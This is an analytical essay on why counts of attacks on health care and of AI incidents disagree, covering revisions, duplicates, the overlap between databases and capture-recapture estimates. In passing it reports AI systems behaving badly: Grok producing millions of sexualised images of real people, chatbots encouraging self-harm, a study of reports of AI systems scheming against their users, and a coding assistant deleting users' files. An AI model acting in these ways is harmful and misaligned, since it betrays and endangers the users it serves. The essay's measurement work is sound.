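The methods chapter of the report on 2025 gives 757 as the number of health workers killed in Gaza in 2025, and a few lines later gives the same number for 2024. The figure for 2025 cannot be right, because the same report counts only 455 health workers killed worldwide that year. The chapter on the Palestinian territory gives 757 as the total since October 2023, and its annual figures for Gaza add up to that total (409 in 2023, 220 in 2024 and 128 in 2025).

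The mistake matters because the methods chapter uses the number as an example of revision. It says the count for Gaza in 2024 rose from 617 in May 2025 to 757 a year later, which suggests that researchers had at first missed 140 deaths. But the earlier figure also looks cumulative. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Occupied Palestinian Territory*, a summary of the 2024 data, put that year's deaths in Gaza at 218 or more, and the latest figure is 220. Most of the 140 added deaths therefore seem to have occurred in 2025.

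### Totals that change after publication

Real revisions can be much larger than that. In May 2024, Insecurity Insight had recorded 146 health workers killed in 2023. A year later, it had recorded 414 for the same period. The report doesn't state which territory these figures cover, so a reader could easily mistake them for world totals. They almost certainly refer to Gaza and the West Bank, because the passage is about those places, the next paragraph contrasts the figures with Sudan, and the latest count for Gaza alone in 2023 is 409.

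The war in Gaza began in October 2023, so the researchers had less than eight months before the first count. They found most of the additional deaths later by checking other sources. In Sudan, the count for 2023 fell only from 56 to 55 over the same year. This could mean that the first count was nearly complete, or that researchers had no list of names to check it against.

The revision of the 2023 count turns a rise in reported deaths from 2023 to 2024 into a fall. The coalition first reported that at least 226 health workers were killed in the Palestinian territory in 2024 (218 in Gaza and eight in the West Bank). That is 55 percent more than the first count for 2023 and 45 percent less than the revised count.

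It is safer to compare the latest figures for both years and print the earlier figures beside them, with a warning that the most recent year has had the least time for late reports to arrive. Statisticians often compare first counts instead, so that both years have had the same time for reports to arrive. That method gives the wrong answer here because the first count for 2023 later nearly tripled, while Gaza's count for 2024 rose by two. A fixed allowance for late reports would fail for the same reason.

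Incident totals change too. The coalition's summary for 2024 reported that incidents in the West Bank had doubled, from 208 in 2023 to 418. A footnote in the next year's report attributes a 2023 figure of 304 to the coalition's annual report for 2024. The latest figures, 307 for 2023 and 422 for 2024, show a rise of 37 percent. The report on 2024 also gives two worldwide totals for that year, 3,607 in the text and 3,623 in a table. Readers need the data behind each number to tell whether the differences come from errors or from counts made on different days.

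Counts change after publication, so every release needs a date and a saved copy that later updates do not overwrite. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition already does some of this. One of its releases stated that the data was as of 15 January 2025 and would change, and its report on 2025 has footnotes giving the earlier totals it replaced. A log of changes would also help by showing, for example, whether Sudan's count fell by one because somebody found a duplicate or because a person reported dead had survived.

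### Duplicates in reports without details

To recognise a duplicate, an editor needs details that both reports share. For 2021, the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition wanted to combine its own incidents with those in the WHO's Surveillance System for Attacks on Health Care (SSA), which gives no location beyond the country. For Myanmar, the SSA had 292 incidents and the coalition's members had apparently collected 411 (the text calls these Syrian, which seems to be a slip). The combined total could have been anywhere from 411, if the members had already recorded every SSA incident, to 703, if they had recorded none of them. The coalition could not tell how many overlapped, so it left out the 292.

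This cautious choice means the total for Myanmar may be much too low. The coalition did add SSA incidents from nine other countries, where the location was equally vague, so some incidents there may have been counted twice. Its report on 2025 no longer lists the SSA as a source. That removes the problem but makes the new total harder to compare with totals from years when the SSA contributed.

AI regulators could face the same difficulty. They might learn of a death linked to a chatbot from the company's report, a relative's complaint and a news article. If the company leaves out the date and the article leaves out the product version, an official may count the death two or three times. Reporting forms should therefore ask for a few details that let officials match reports, such as the date, the country and the product, even if the public never sees them.

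### One attack with several targets

Many attacks affect more than one part of a health service. Suppose an air strike damages a hospital, kills two nurses and destroys an ambulance, and on the same day soldiers arrest a doctor at home. The coalition would record two incidents. Its categories overlap, so it would count the strike once each under facilities, health workers and transport, and the arrest once under health workers.

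| What is counted | Air strike | Arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents affecting facilities | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incidents affecting health workers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents affecting transport | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Health workers killed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up the three categories gives four incidents instead of two. The system works well as long as readers take the total from the first row and use the other rows only to see what the attacks affected.

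Even people close to the data confuse the number of incidents with the number of facilities. The letter that opens the report on 2025 refers to "790 hospitals damaged or destroyed", but the summary a few pages later gives 790 as the number of times an attack damaged or destroyed a health facility. Facilities include clinics and pharmacies, and attackers can hit the same building repeatedly. In Gaza, at least 21 hospitals were damaged more than once between October 2023 and December 2025. The number of different hospitals damaged worldwide must therefore be well below 790.

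The OECD's AI monitor used to undercount types of harm. Until November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, its software could assign several harmed groups to an incident but only one type of harm. A fake nude image can violate a person's rights, cause psychological harm and damage their reputation, but the monitor would have recorded only one of these harms. Newer entries can have several types. The OECD is relabelling the older ones with the new method, and until it finishes, a rise in any one type of harm may come from the change in coding.

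### Incidents, reports and variants

The AI Incident Database records events separately from the evidence for them. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short account of an event, with all the reports about it attached. If a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

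Counting reports gives a much higher total than counting incidents. The database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. The number of reports rises with press interest even when the number of incidents does not. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, uses the database's figures to say that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and then that "incidents" in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The wording leaves it unclear whether both comparisons count the same thing.

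New incident IDs are often assigned to older events, such as those reported in Kosovo's local press, so a chart should use the date of the incident. But that date can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's *Consumers* page lists a worldwide network of investment scams with deepfake celebrity endorsements as a single incident, dated 1 January 2020. A chart by year would count the whole network as one incident in 2020 and none in later years.

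Some AI systems repeat the same failure many times. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If people reported every Palestinian whom the system misidentified, editors would soon be overwhelmed by writing a full record for each. The paper proposed the "variant", an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harm as one already on file. Each variant is numbered under the original incident, so the third variant of Incident 50 could be AIID:50.3. The letters identify the database, so regulators in different countries could use the same format without giving different incidents the same identifier.

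Variants work well when editors know the cause, but often editors do not. If the system involved in either of two incidents is unknown, the guide advises editors to link them only as "related". Investigators may later learn that the two are variants of each other, which lowers the number of separate incidents even though the events themselves have not changed. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn that merging duplicate names of companies and products can change the counts for each, and they advise researchers to record the date of the data they used.

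The guide also allows some deliberate double counting. A coordinated campaign can have its own incident ID, and so can a single event within it that deserves a separate record. The separate record helps people find the event, but anyone who adds up incident IDs counts the event twice. Editors link such records as related, but they also use that label for events that do not overlap. A separate "part of" label would let researchers leave out the duplicates.

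### How the OECD groups news articles

The OECD's monitor uses software to determine what counts as one event. Event Registry first groups the news articles. A program then compares each group's summary with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model is used to assess whether the group belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new incident or hazard in the monitor.

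The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death may lead to a lawsuit months later and a verdict years after that, and each could create another entry. Some of the monitor's entries must therefore be repeats. The most serious cases are probably the most likely to be counted more than once, because newspapers follow them the longest.

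### The Grok images under three counting rules

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) estimates that Grok generated around three million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors.

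| Counting rule | What gets a number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By episode (AI Incident Database) | The whole wave of images | 1 |
| By news coverage (OECD monitor) | Each group of articles that the software treats as separate | At least 6 |
| By output | Each image | About 3,000,000 |

The AI Incident Database treats the wave as Incident 1329. An early copy of the database's page for The Atlantic's *The Unspeakable, Enabled* (2026) listed five reports under this incident, and a later copy of its page for The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) listed 28. The incident count stayed at one, so the editors' rule worked as intended.

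The OECD monitor's six or more entries run from 2 January, with OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), to at least 23 January. Some later entries report new developments, such as Grok continuing to produce these images after xAI had restricted it. But most of the difference between a count of one and a count of six comes from how long the coverage lasted.

Counting episodes shows how many separate failures AI companies have had, but it gives Grok's three million images the same weight as the bus that hit a wall in Toyooka. Counting images shows the scale, but if every other incident in the database counted once, Grok's images would outnumber them all by more than a thousand to one, and nothing else would be visible in a chart of annual totals. Counting news groups is the least useful of the three because the result depends on how long journalists stayed interested.

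None of these rules gives the number of people harmed. One person may appear in hundreds of the images, so that number could be far below three million, and nobody can work it out from the count of images.

### One fault and thousands of users

Attack monitors deal with scale by counting each attack as one event and recording the casualties within that entry. An AI database could do the same. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to 4,000 users, and two of them go to hospital. The database would add one incident, with 4,000 harmful answers and two people injured. If only the company knows the number of harmful answers, the entry could give a range or leave that field blank. The core fields in the AI Incident Database's guide name the groups harmed but don't include these counts.

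The number of users affected should not decide whether an event counts as an incident. Atherton and McGregor make this point about service failures. They treat a chatbot outage that affects thousands of people as an inconvenience, unless it has a more serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

Most attacks on hospitals can be told apart by place and time, but a chatbot can fail in forty countries at once, so it is harder to decide where one AI incident ends and the next begins. One practical test is whether a single fix would have stopped all the harm. xAI could have blocked the images of real people with one change to its product, so those images count as one incident. No single company could have stopped deepfake scams run by unconnected criminals with different tools, so each criminal operation should be its own incident. By this test, the worldwide investment scams may be too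 broad for one record. The test will sometimes fail early on, when the cause is unknown, and editors would then have to merge or split incidents and log the change.

Deaths should have a second list, with one entry for each person. If three people die after conversations with the same chatbot, their cases may be variants of one fault, but a reader should still be able to see that there were three deaths. A private identifier for each person would also prevent double counting when a lawsuit and a newspaper article describe the same death. The lists of names from Gaza show that each entry should include the date and place of death from the start, because adding them later is very slow. The published version can omit names, since relatives may not want them made public.

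## Why databases of the same events disagree

Two databases can both be accurate and still disagree, because each may hold real events that the other lacks. Two lists of 100 attacks could contain the same 100 events or 200 different ones, so measuring their overlap requires comparing them event by event. Overlap is the share of all distinct events in the two databases that appear in both. For attacks on health care, the most detailed comparison across many countries found an overlap of about 13 percent. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for AI incidents.

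### Matching two lists from 2017

Parada and colleagues examined a discrepancy found during work on the coalition's report for 2017. WHO and Insecurity Insight had collected similar numbers of publicly reported attacks, 264 and 238, but the two lists had surprisingly little in common. The researchers excluded confidential reports, and also Syria, where too many records lacked the details needed for matching. After filtering both lists by WHO's definition and emergency countries, they had 165 events from WHO and 122 from Insecurity Insight.

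Two coders, working separately, then looked for each event's counterpart on the other list. They compared the date, the location, and the name of the facility or victim, and counted a match if at least two of the three agreed. For example, if one list had a nurse shot in a certain town on 3 May and the other had an unnamed health worker shot there on the same day, the two entries would count as one event. The coders discussed 16 doubtful pairs, sometimes after searching the web for more information, and accepted four as matches.

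Thirty-three events were on both lists, 132 were only on WHO's and 89 were only on Insecurity Insight's. The two organisations shared about 13 percent of the 254 distinct events, and in 22 of the 31 countries they shared none.

Lists of different lengths can never overlap completely, so it also helps to check what share of each list appears in the other. These shares were still low. WHO had found 27 percent of Insecurity Insight's events, and Insecurity Insight had found 20 percent of WHO's.

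The coders may have missed some matches. Forty events, 34 of them on Insecurity Insight's list, had no specific location, so the coders could match them only if both the date and the name agreed. But even if all 40 had a counterpart that the coders missed, the overlap would rise only to about a third.

### What explains the small overlap

Differences in definition can't explain much of the disagreement, because by this stage every event on either list met the same definition. The organisations' habits mattered more, as Insecurity Insight looked for obstacles to aid and WHO mostly did not. None of the 31 events that affected only access to care or its delivery appeared on both lists, but excluding them would raise the overlap only from 13 to 15 percent.

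Differences in the countries covered explain somewhat more of the disagreement. WHO's list covered 23 countries and Insecurity Insight's covered 26, but only 18 of the 31 countries were on both lists, so the other 13 could not have produced a match. In nine of those 18 countries, the two organisations still had no recorded attacks in common.

Parada and colleagues think the best explanation is that the databases use different sources, and above all that WHO took half of its events from the conflict database ACLED. (They contradict themselves on whether Insecurity Insight's list contained any ACLED events that year.) Differences in sources probably do explain some of the gap, but ACLED alone cannot explain all of it. Removing WHO's 83 ACLED events would raise the overlap to 19 percent at most, and only if none of them had a match.

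Therefore, none of these causes explains most of the disagreement on its own. The most likely explanation for the rest is that reports of attacks were scattered across a huge number of outlets and each organisation saw only a small part of them. If so, many other attacks were probably on neither list.

The 33 events that both organisations found were not typical. Nine of them (27 percent) affected Médecins Sans Frontières or the Red Cross, compared with 13 percent of the events on only one list. Seven happened in capitals or other large cities. Nineteen were attacks on medical staff and nine were attacks on facilities.

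Keeping only the events that appear in both databases, to get more reliable data, favours attacks on famous organisations in places with many journalists. The same filter applied to AI would probably keep incidents involving ChatGPT or Tesla and drop an incident involving a benefits agency's software that only a local paper covered.

### Five wars in two databases

The databases still disagreed after WHO switched to field reports. The public records of the SSA and the SHCC dataset show uneven results for five recent wars, each counted from its outbreak or main escalation to the end of 2024.

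| Territory | Counted from | SSA | SHCC dataset | SHCC total relative to SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | February 2021 | 443 | 1,492 | 3.4 times |
| Sudan | April 2023 | 136 | 461 | 3.4 times |
| Palestinian territory | October 2023 | 1,338 | 1,678 | 1.3 times |
| Lebanon | October 2023 | 160 | 153 | Nearly equal |
| Ukraine | February 2022 | 2,212 | 1,670 | 0.8 times |
| Total | | 4,289 | 5,454 | 1.3 times |

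The SHCC dataset has 1,165 more attacks in total, but the differences within individual wars are large and go in both directions. In Ukraine, WHO recorded 542 more attacks than the coalition, probably because of the health ministry's cooperation. In Myanmar, the coalition recorded more than three times as many as WHO. A researcher who ranked the five wars by number of attacks would find Ukraine far ahead of the Palestinian territory in one database and almost level with it in the other.

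The databases also differ in how many abductions and arrests of health workers they record. For the five wars, the SSA has 172 abductions and the SHCC dataset has 87. This fits Insecurity Insight's view that WHO hears more about kidnappings through confidential channels. Insecurity Insight expected the same for arrests, but the SHCC dataset has 1,333 and the SSA has 856, even if arrests and detentions are added together. Some of this may be due to labelling, since different coders can record the same seizure by soldiers as an abduction or an arrest.

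The two databases agree much better on timing. In all five wars, both record the most attacks in the same three-month period. That was the first three months everywhere except Lebanon, where attacks peaked around the Israeli invasion in the autumn of 2024. But after the early peak in the Palestinian territory, the next peak comes in the seventh month of the war in the SHCC dataset and in the tenth in the SSA.

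A database that always misses the same share of events can still show a trend. In Sudan, the SSA recorded 50 attacks in the first three months and the SHCC dataset recorded 172. For the rest of the period, the totals were 86 and 289. The SHCC count was about 3.4 times the SSA count both early and late, so the two databases give much the same picture of how the violence changed.

In Myanmar, the gap between the two databases widened. For the three months after the military coup, the SSA recorded 183 attacks and the SHCC dataset 212. Over the following 44 months, the SSA added 260 and the SHCC dataset added 1,280. The monthly rate fell by about 90 percent in the SSA and about 60 percent in the SHCC dataset. WHO may have lost sources in Myanmar, or the coalition's sources may have improved. The totals don't show which happened, but someone who used only the SSA could easily conclude that hospitals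 in Myanmar had become almost safe.

### Trends in opposite directions

The worldwide totals moved in opposite directions. According to Insecurity Insight, the number of incidents in the SHCC dataset rose by 62 percent from 2022 to 2024, while the number in the SSA fell by 7 percent. These percentages imply that the gap between the two annual totals grew from roughly 500 to almost 2,000. A diplomat who says attacks are soaring and a government that says they are falling could both be quoting a database correctly.

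Neither trend is reliable for the world as a whole. Better searching raised the coalition's later counts, and gradually losing informants in a country such as Myanmar would lower WHO's. It would be more sensible to look at countries where both organisations have had steady access, and to treat the global total as a sum of counts from places with very different coverage.

For 2025, the SSA had recorded 1,385 attacks in 19 countries by April 2026, compared with the coalition's 2,546 in 33 countries. WHO's own figure has since reached 1,426, presumably because of late reports. The gap again varied by country. In Ukraine, where WHO had previously recorded more, the coalition recorded 613 and WHO 582. In the Palestinian territory, the coalition recorded 625 and WHO 461. The coalition also recorded 325 incidents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 259 in Myanmar, while WHO recorded no more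 than 70 in either country.

Both totals were lower than in 2024, by about 30 percent for the coalition and 15 percent for WHO. Insecurity Insight attributes the decline in its own data largely to the ceasefire in Gaza. The fall in both counts makes a real decline more believable but does not prove it, because the cuts to aid in 2025 could have lowered both.

### Why the SSA cannot be matched event by event

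Comparing the SSA and the SHCC dataset event by event would answer many of these questions, but outsiders cannot do this because WHO withholds the town and the facility's name. The coders for 2017 compared events by date, town and facility name, and required two of the three to match. Of these, WHO publishes only the date, so no SSA attack could be matched under that rule.

When attacks are few, a researcher might be able to match records in the two databases using only the date, the type of attack and the number of casualties. In the first three months of the war in Lebanon, the SSA recorded four attacks and the SHCC dataset recorded 11, so there were few possible pairs. In the Palestinian territory, the SSA recorded 653 attacks in the first three months and the SHCC dataset recorded 918. On an average day, the researcher would have to match about seven attacks with ten others, many of them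 air strikes on the same few cities.

WHO could solve this without publishing any locations. Someone both organisations trust could compare the full records in confidence and release only the number of matches for each country and type of attack. Exchanging scrambled codes in place of hospital names would offer little protection, because a country has few enough hospitals that anyone with a list of them could scramble every name in the same way and see which codes matched.

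AI regulators are likely to face the same problem, because companies will send them reports in confidence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the European Union's AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to consolidate them. An incident involving a hospital's diagnostic tool built on a large language model could lead to one report to a national authority and another to the AI Office, with nothing to show that both concern the same patient.

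### Four AI collections and their totals

The public AI databases differ in size even more than the monitors of attacks on health care do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used three of the AI databases in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* to study how companies and authorities respond to incidents, and their dataset includes a recent figure for AIAAIC's size.

| Collection | Size | How it finds events | Who decides what to include |
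|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Running number 1828 (November 2026) | Articles that contributors submit | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | A commercial news service | Software |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 entries in the data of Popchanovska and colleagues | Public submissions and its own team | Human editors |
| MIT tracker | Drawn from the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database's editors |

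The MIT tracker can differ from the AI Incident Database only in how it classifies events.

The two largest collections differ in the same way as the 2017 lists, since the OECD's software works rather like WHO's keyword alerts and the AI Incident Database depends on what people happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in an article when they come across one. If a few of those people change jobs or lose interest, the database's coverage could change noticeably.

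The public can fill gaps in some collections more easily than in others. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that the OECD monitor did not accept open submissions, while the other two databases did. Readers could not add incidents that the OECD's software had missed.

Published totals are a poor guide even to a single database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. But AIAAIC reportedly had more than 1,100 entries the year before, and its identification numbers had already passed 1,400. The figure of 905 presumably leaves out some kinds of entry, such as controversies.

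In the first half of 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 14,530 incidents and hazards. By November, the first had grown by about 25 percent and the second by about 30 percent. These similar growth rates are weak evidence of a common trend in AI harm, because searches of old newspapers and repeated entries also add to the totals.

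### The same question put to two AI databases

Mengesha and colleagues provide a better comparison. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users who sought support. They used a language model to find relevant entries in both databases, then inspected the results themselves.

| Entries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
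| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| AI Incident Database, cases of individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, cases of individual people | 1 | 3 |

The OECD monitor had several times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, and its count had grown almost tenfold in a year, but most of the entries were repeats or articles about the problem in general. With those removed, it had only half as many individual cases as the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database also needed cleaning, because its 12 matches for 2025 included three reports of safety tests and three entries that covered a broad pattern instead of one event.

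After cleaning, both databases show a threefold rise. This resembles the wars, where the levels differed but the timing mostly matched. However, the numbers here are so small that one more case would change the result. The researchers also used the monitor's own filters for country and type of harm to narrow the OECD entries, so they would have missed any case that the OECD's software had mislabelled.

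Measuring overlap is useful because the counts alone don't show whether the three OECD cases were among the six in the AI Incident Database. If all three were, the OECD monitor added no new cases on this question. If none were, the two databases together had nine cases, and each had missed at least a third of them.

### How to measure overlap between AI databases

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, have come closest. They needed a single list of incidents to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. In September 2026 they took records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and removed OECD entries where no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed. They also merged records of the same event, so that a death and the lawsuit that followed counted as one incident.

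The merged list has 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The researchers merged any OECD duplicate into the matching incident from the other two databases, so the 6,129 should be events that only the OECD had. Even if the OECD monitor also contained all 2,872 of the others, it would share only 32 percent of all the incidents with the other two databases, and the true share is probably well below that.

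The merged list also suggests that many entries in the OECD total are not separate incidents. Earlier in the year the OECD monitor had labelled 9,218 entries as incidents, so at least 3,000 of them must have been left out because they were repeats, duplicated incidents in the other databases, or did not meet the test for harm or AI involvement.

A proper overlap study could build on this work and on the method for 2017:

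1. Save copies of the three databases on the same day, and choose a year far enough back for late reports to have arrived.
2. Have two people apply one definition to every entry, and remove forecasts, general articles and controversies without harm.
3. Merge repeats within each database, since six OECD entries about the same images would otherwise produce either one match and five false differences or six matches.
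4. Match the remaining incidents across the databases, and have people check a random sample of both the matches and the rejected pairs.
5. Publish the overlap for each pair of databases, broken down by country, language and type of harm, along with the share of each database that the others had found.

The fourth step would need a different rule from the one for attacks on hospitals. Requiring two out of three details to match works when the details are a date, a town and a hospital's name. But two unrelated AI events could easily involve the same product in the same week, because so many people use ChatGPT. A rule for AI might require a match on the product, the kind of harm and something more specific, such as a named victim, a court case, or a place and date.

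Software could suggest the pairs. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats linking new reports to existing incidents in the AI Incident Database as a search for the incident closest in meaning. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) removed repeats from 895 social media reports of AI systems apparently scheming against their users. A program first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. The researchers also reviewed 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this process could both miss duplicates and merge separate events. A long time window makes wrong merges more likely for popular products, since two users may well lose their files to the same coding assistant in the same month.

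Matching entries across databases would be much easier for AI incidents than for attacks on health care, because the public AI databases link to the articles behind each entry. If two entries cite the same article about a single event, they almost certainly describe the same event. Researchers could also use shared articles to judge how independent the databases are.

### Shared identifiers and the case for one database

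Most of this work would be unnecessary if every database used the same identifier for each event. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a collection of failures by AI agents, gives each record a permanent number that is separate from its classification. The idea comes from software security, where one list numbers individual flaws and another describes types of weakness. With shared numbers, databases could classify an incident differently and readers could still tell that the records describe the same incident. One incident, in which hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, shows how classifications can differ. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers of the system alongside Meta, while Allmendinger and colleagues set the database's labels aside and follow the AI Act's definition of a deployer.

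This doesn't require a new institution. An editor who adds an incident to the AI Incident Database could search the OECD monitor and AIAAIC and link to the corresponding entries. At the database's 2026 growth rate, editors would need to do this for about two incidents a day. The links must allow one incident to match several entries elsewhere, because the databases differ in what they count as a single event. Volunteers could link older incidents, starting with those that involved deaths.

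Identifiers work only if records contain enough detail to assign them correctly. Reporting forms should ask for the date, country and product. Every database and regulator should also hold the developer's name, the kind of harm, and some way to recognise the victim or the legal case, even if some of this stays confidential.

Some people would go further and merge all the databases into one. Legislators want one number, and separate totals let people choose whichever suits their argument. A merged list also includes more events than any of its sources, and Allmendinger and colleagues needed one for their study. Pooling entries without merging them is worse. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from three databases without removing duplicates across them, so an incident recorded in all three counts three times in their total.

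But those researchers also published their main results for each database separately. They measured how often press reports of AI incidents mention responses that an existing classification of safety measures had no separate categories for, such as lawsuits, fines, product withdrawals and denials. These made up 37 percent of the responses in both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 42 percent in the OECD monitor. Three similar results from collections with different editors are more convincing than one combined percentage, even though all three collections rely on the press and share some incidents.

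A single database would lose that check. If WHO and the coalition had merged their data in 2018 and published only the total, nobody could see that WHO had recorded more attacks than the coalition in Ukraine and far fewer in Myanmar. The total would have risen or fallen as either organization's data collection improved or worsened. A merged database would also need one definition of an incident, and the OECD, a group of volunteer editors and the state of New York have good reasons to want different ones. Some reports could never go into it, because companies or witnesses gave them in confidence.

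Separate databases with a shared index would probably work better for AI. The index would list each distinct incident once, with its identifier and the databases that hold it. Readers could count the entries to get a single total and see how much of that total depended on one source. Each year, the index's maintainers could publish the combined count, the separate counts and the overlap, so that readers hear from the people who know the data best when the counts move in different directions.

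## Estimating the incidents that no database holds

If two databases of the same kind of event share few entries, many other events are probably in neither. Statisticians estimate how many with capture-recapture, which infers the likely total from the overlap between incomplete lists. For 2017, this method suggests that WHO and Insecurity Insight together recorded fewer than half of the publicly reported attacks on health care. The estimate is rough because the two lists did not meet the method's conditions, and the AI databases would probably be even further from meeting them.

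### How capture-recapture works

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. For example, a biologist nets 100 fish from a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 50 fish and finds marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

Two lists of attacks can stand in for the two catches. WHO's list for 2017 had 165 attacks and Insecurity Insight's had 122, and 33 attacks appeared on both. WHO had therefore found 27 percent of Insecurity Insight's attacks. If it found the same share of all attacks, its own 165 were 27 percent of the total:

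165 × 122 / 33 = 610

This simple formula tends to give too high a figure when there are few matches, and it gives no answer when there are none. Statisticians usually prefer a version that Douglas Chapman published in 1951, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

(165 + 1) × (122 + 1) / (33 + 1) − 1 ≈ 600

A rough 95 percent interval is 449 to 750. It accounts for chance in which attacks appeared on both lists, but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

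Parada and colleagues give 637 instead of 600 because they divided by 32 instead of 34. They say they used Chapman's formula, but their printed version subtracts one from the 33 matches where Chapman's adds one. This makes little difference, since 637 is well inside the interval.

A more important slip is the article's statement that each dataset captured about 45 percent of the publicly reported attacks. On the standard estimate, WHO's list held about 28 percent, Insecurity Insight's about 20 percent, and the two together about 42 percent. The 45 percent figure seems to come from dividing 287 by 637, but 287 is the length of both lists added together, which counts the 33 shared attacks twice. Quoting that figure makes each database look roughly twice as complete as it was. The corrected figures strengthen the article's conclusion that neither organisation found even half of the attacks.

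### What can push the estimate up or down

The method works only if being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. If both organisations use the same sources, such as a news agency, they will find many of the same attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate will also be too low if some attacks are easier for everyone to find. Attacks on Médecins Sans Frontières or the Red Cross made up a larger share of the matched events than of the rest, which suggests that an organisation's fame made attacks on it more likely to appear on both lists.

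Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the coders missed ten, the correct estimate would be 463. If they missed a counterpart for each of the 40 events without a specific location, it would be 275, not far above the 214 distinct events that would then remain on the lists.

The organisations also focused on different types of attack. Insecurity Insight looked for obstruction and WHO mostly did not, so an obstruction event on one list was less likely than average to be on the other. One remedy is to estimate each type of attack separately and add up the results, which gives about 524 attacks. But that total includes 89 attacks that affected only access to care or its delivery. No attacks of this type were matched between the lists, so the 89 is close to guesswork.

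| Assumption | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|
| 33 matches, as published | 600 |
| 10 more matches | 463 |
| 40 more matches | 275 |
| Each type of attack estimated separately | 524 |

Parada and colleagues present their figure as a minimum, which would be right if shared sources were the only problem. But the figure could be too high as well as too low, so it is safer to treat it as a rough guess. They also call it crude and acknowledge that their data did not meet the method's strict conditions.

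Even a perfect calculation would have covered only part of the violence. The method cannot estimate attacks that no journalist or organisation reported publicly, because they had no chance of being on either list. For Myanmar, where neither list had any attacks, Chapman's formula gives zero, although the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country that year. The estimate also leaves out Syria, where 207 of the 302 attacks that WHO recorded worldwide in 2016 happened, according to *Public health round-up*, a WHO news digest.

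The 2017 lists are good evidence that both organisations missed many publicly reported attacks, quite possibly more than they found between them, but not that there were 600.

### Checking the databases on the ground

A more direct way to find out what a database misses is to search one area thoroughly for attacks and compare the results with the database. *Determining the scope of attacks on health in four governorates of Syria* did this for 2016. The Syrian American Medical Society hired eight people who lived in the four governorates. When they heard of an attack, they waited until it was over, went to the site, interviewed staff and witnesses, and took photographs or video where relevant.

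The researchers then compared the society's records with those of Physicians for Human Rights, which worked remotely, mainly from news reports and social media. They compared only attacks on health facilities, because Physicians for Human Rights did not record other kinds. The society's field collectors recorded 177 such attacks and Physicians for Human Rights recorded 90, with 60 attacks appearing in both sets. Physicians for Human Rights had confirmed about a third of the attacks that the field collectors found. But even though the field collectors lived nearby, they missed 30 attacks that Physicians for Human Rights confirmed.

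Physicians for Human Rights had received reports of at least 234 attacks in the same area and period, but published only the 90 it could confirm under its strict corroboration rules. Some of the 117 attacks that only the field collectors recorded were probably among the reports it had not confirmed, so part of the apparent underreporting came from careful verification.

Chapman's formula would give about 265 attacks on facilities in the four governorates. The researchers decided against such an estimate because they could not be sure that the two lists were independent. This was sensible, because two large hospitals in Aleppo were each attacked more than ten times that year, and news of attacks on places like that is likely to reach the compilers of both lists.

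The field collectors' list had its own bias. Of the 200 attacks they recorded, 91.5 percent involved aerial bombs and only eight were mainly on staff. The researchers think they probably undercounted obstruction and assaults on individuals, because these attract less attention than bombs.

In *Healthcare under fire*, Kostandova, OKeeffe and colleagues (2025) studied a war with few air strikes. They looked for attacks in three prefectures of the Central African Republic between 2016 and 2020. They combined internal reports from International Medical Corps, an aid organisation that supports clinics there, with 36 interviews, a national radio station's articles, Insecurity Insight's public data and records from an organisation that wished to remain anonymous.

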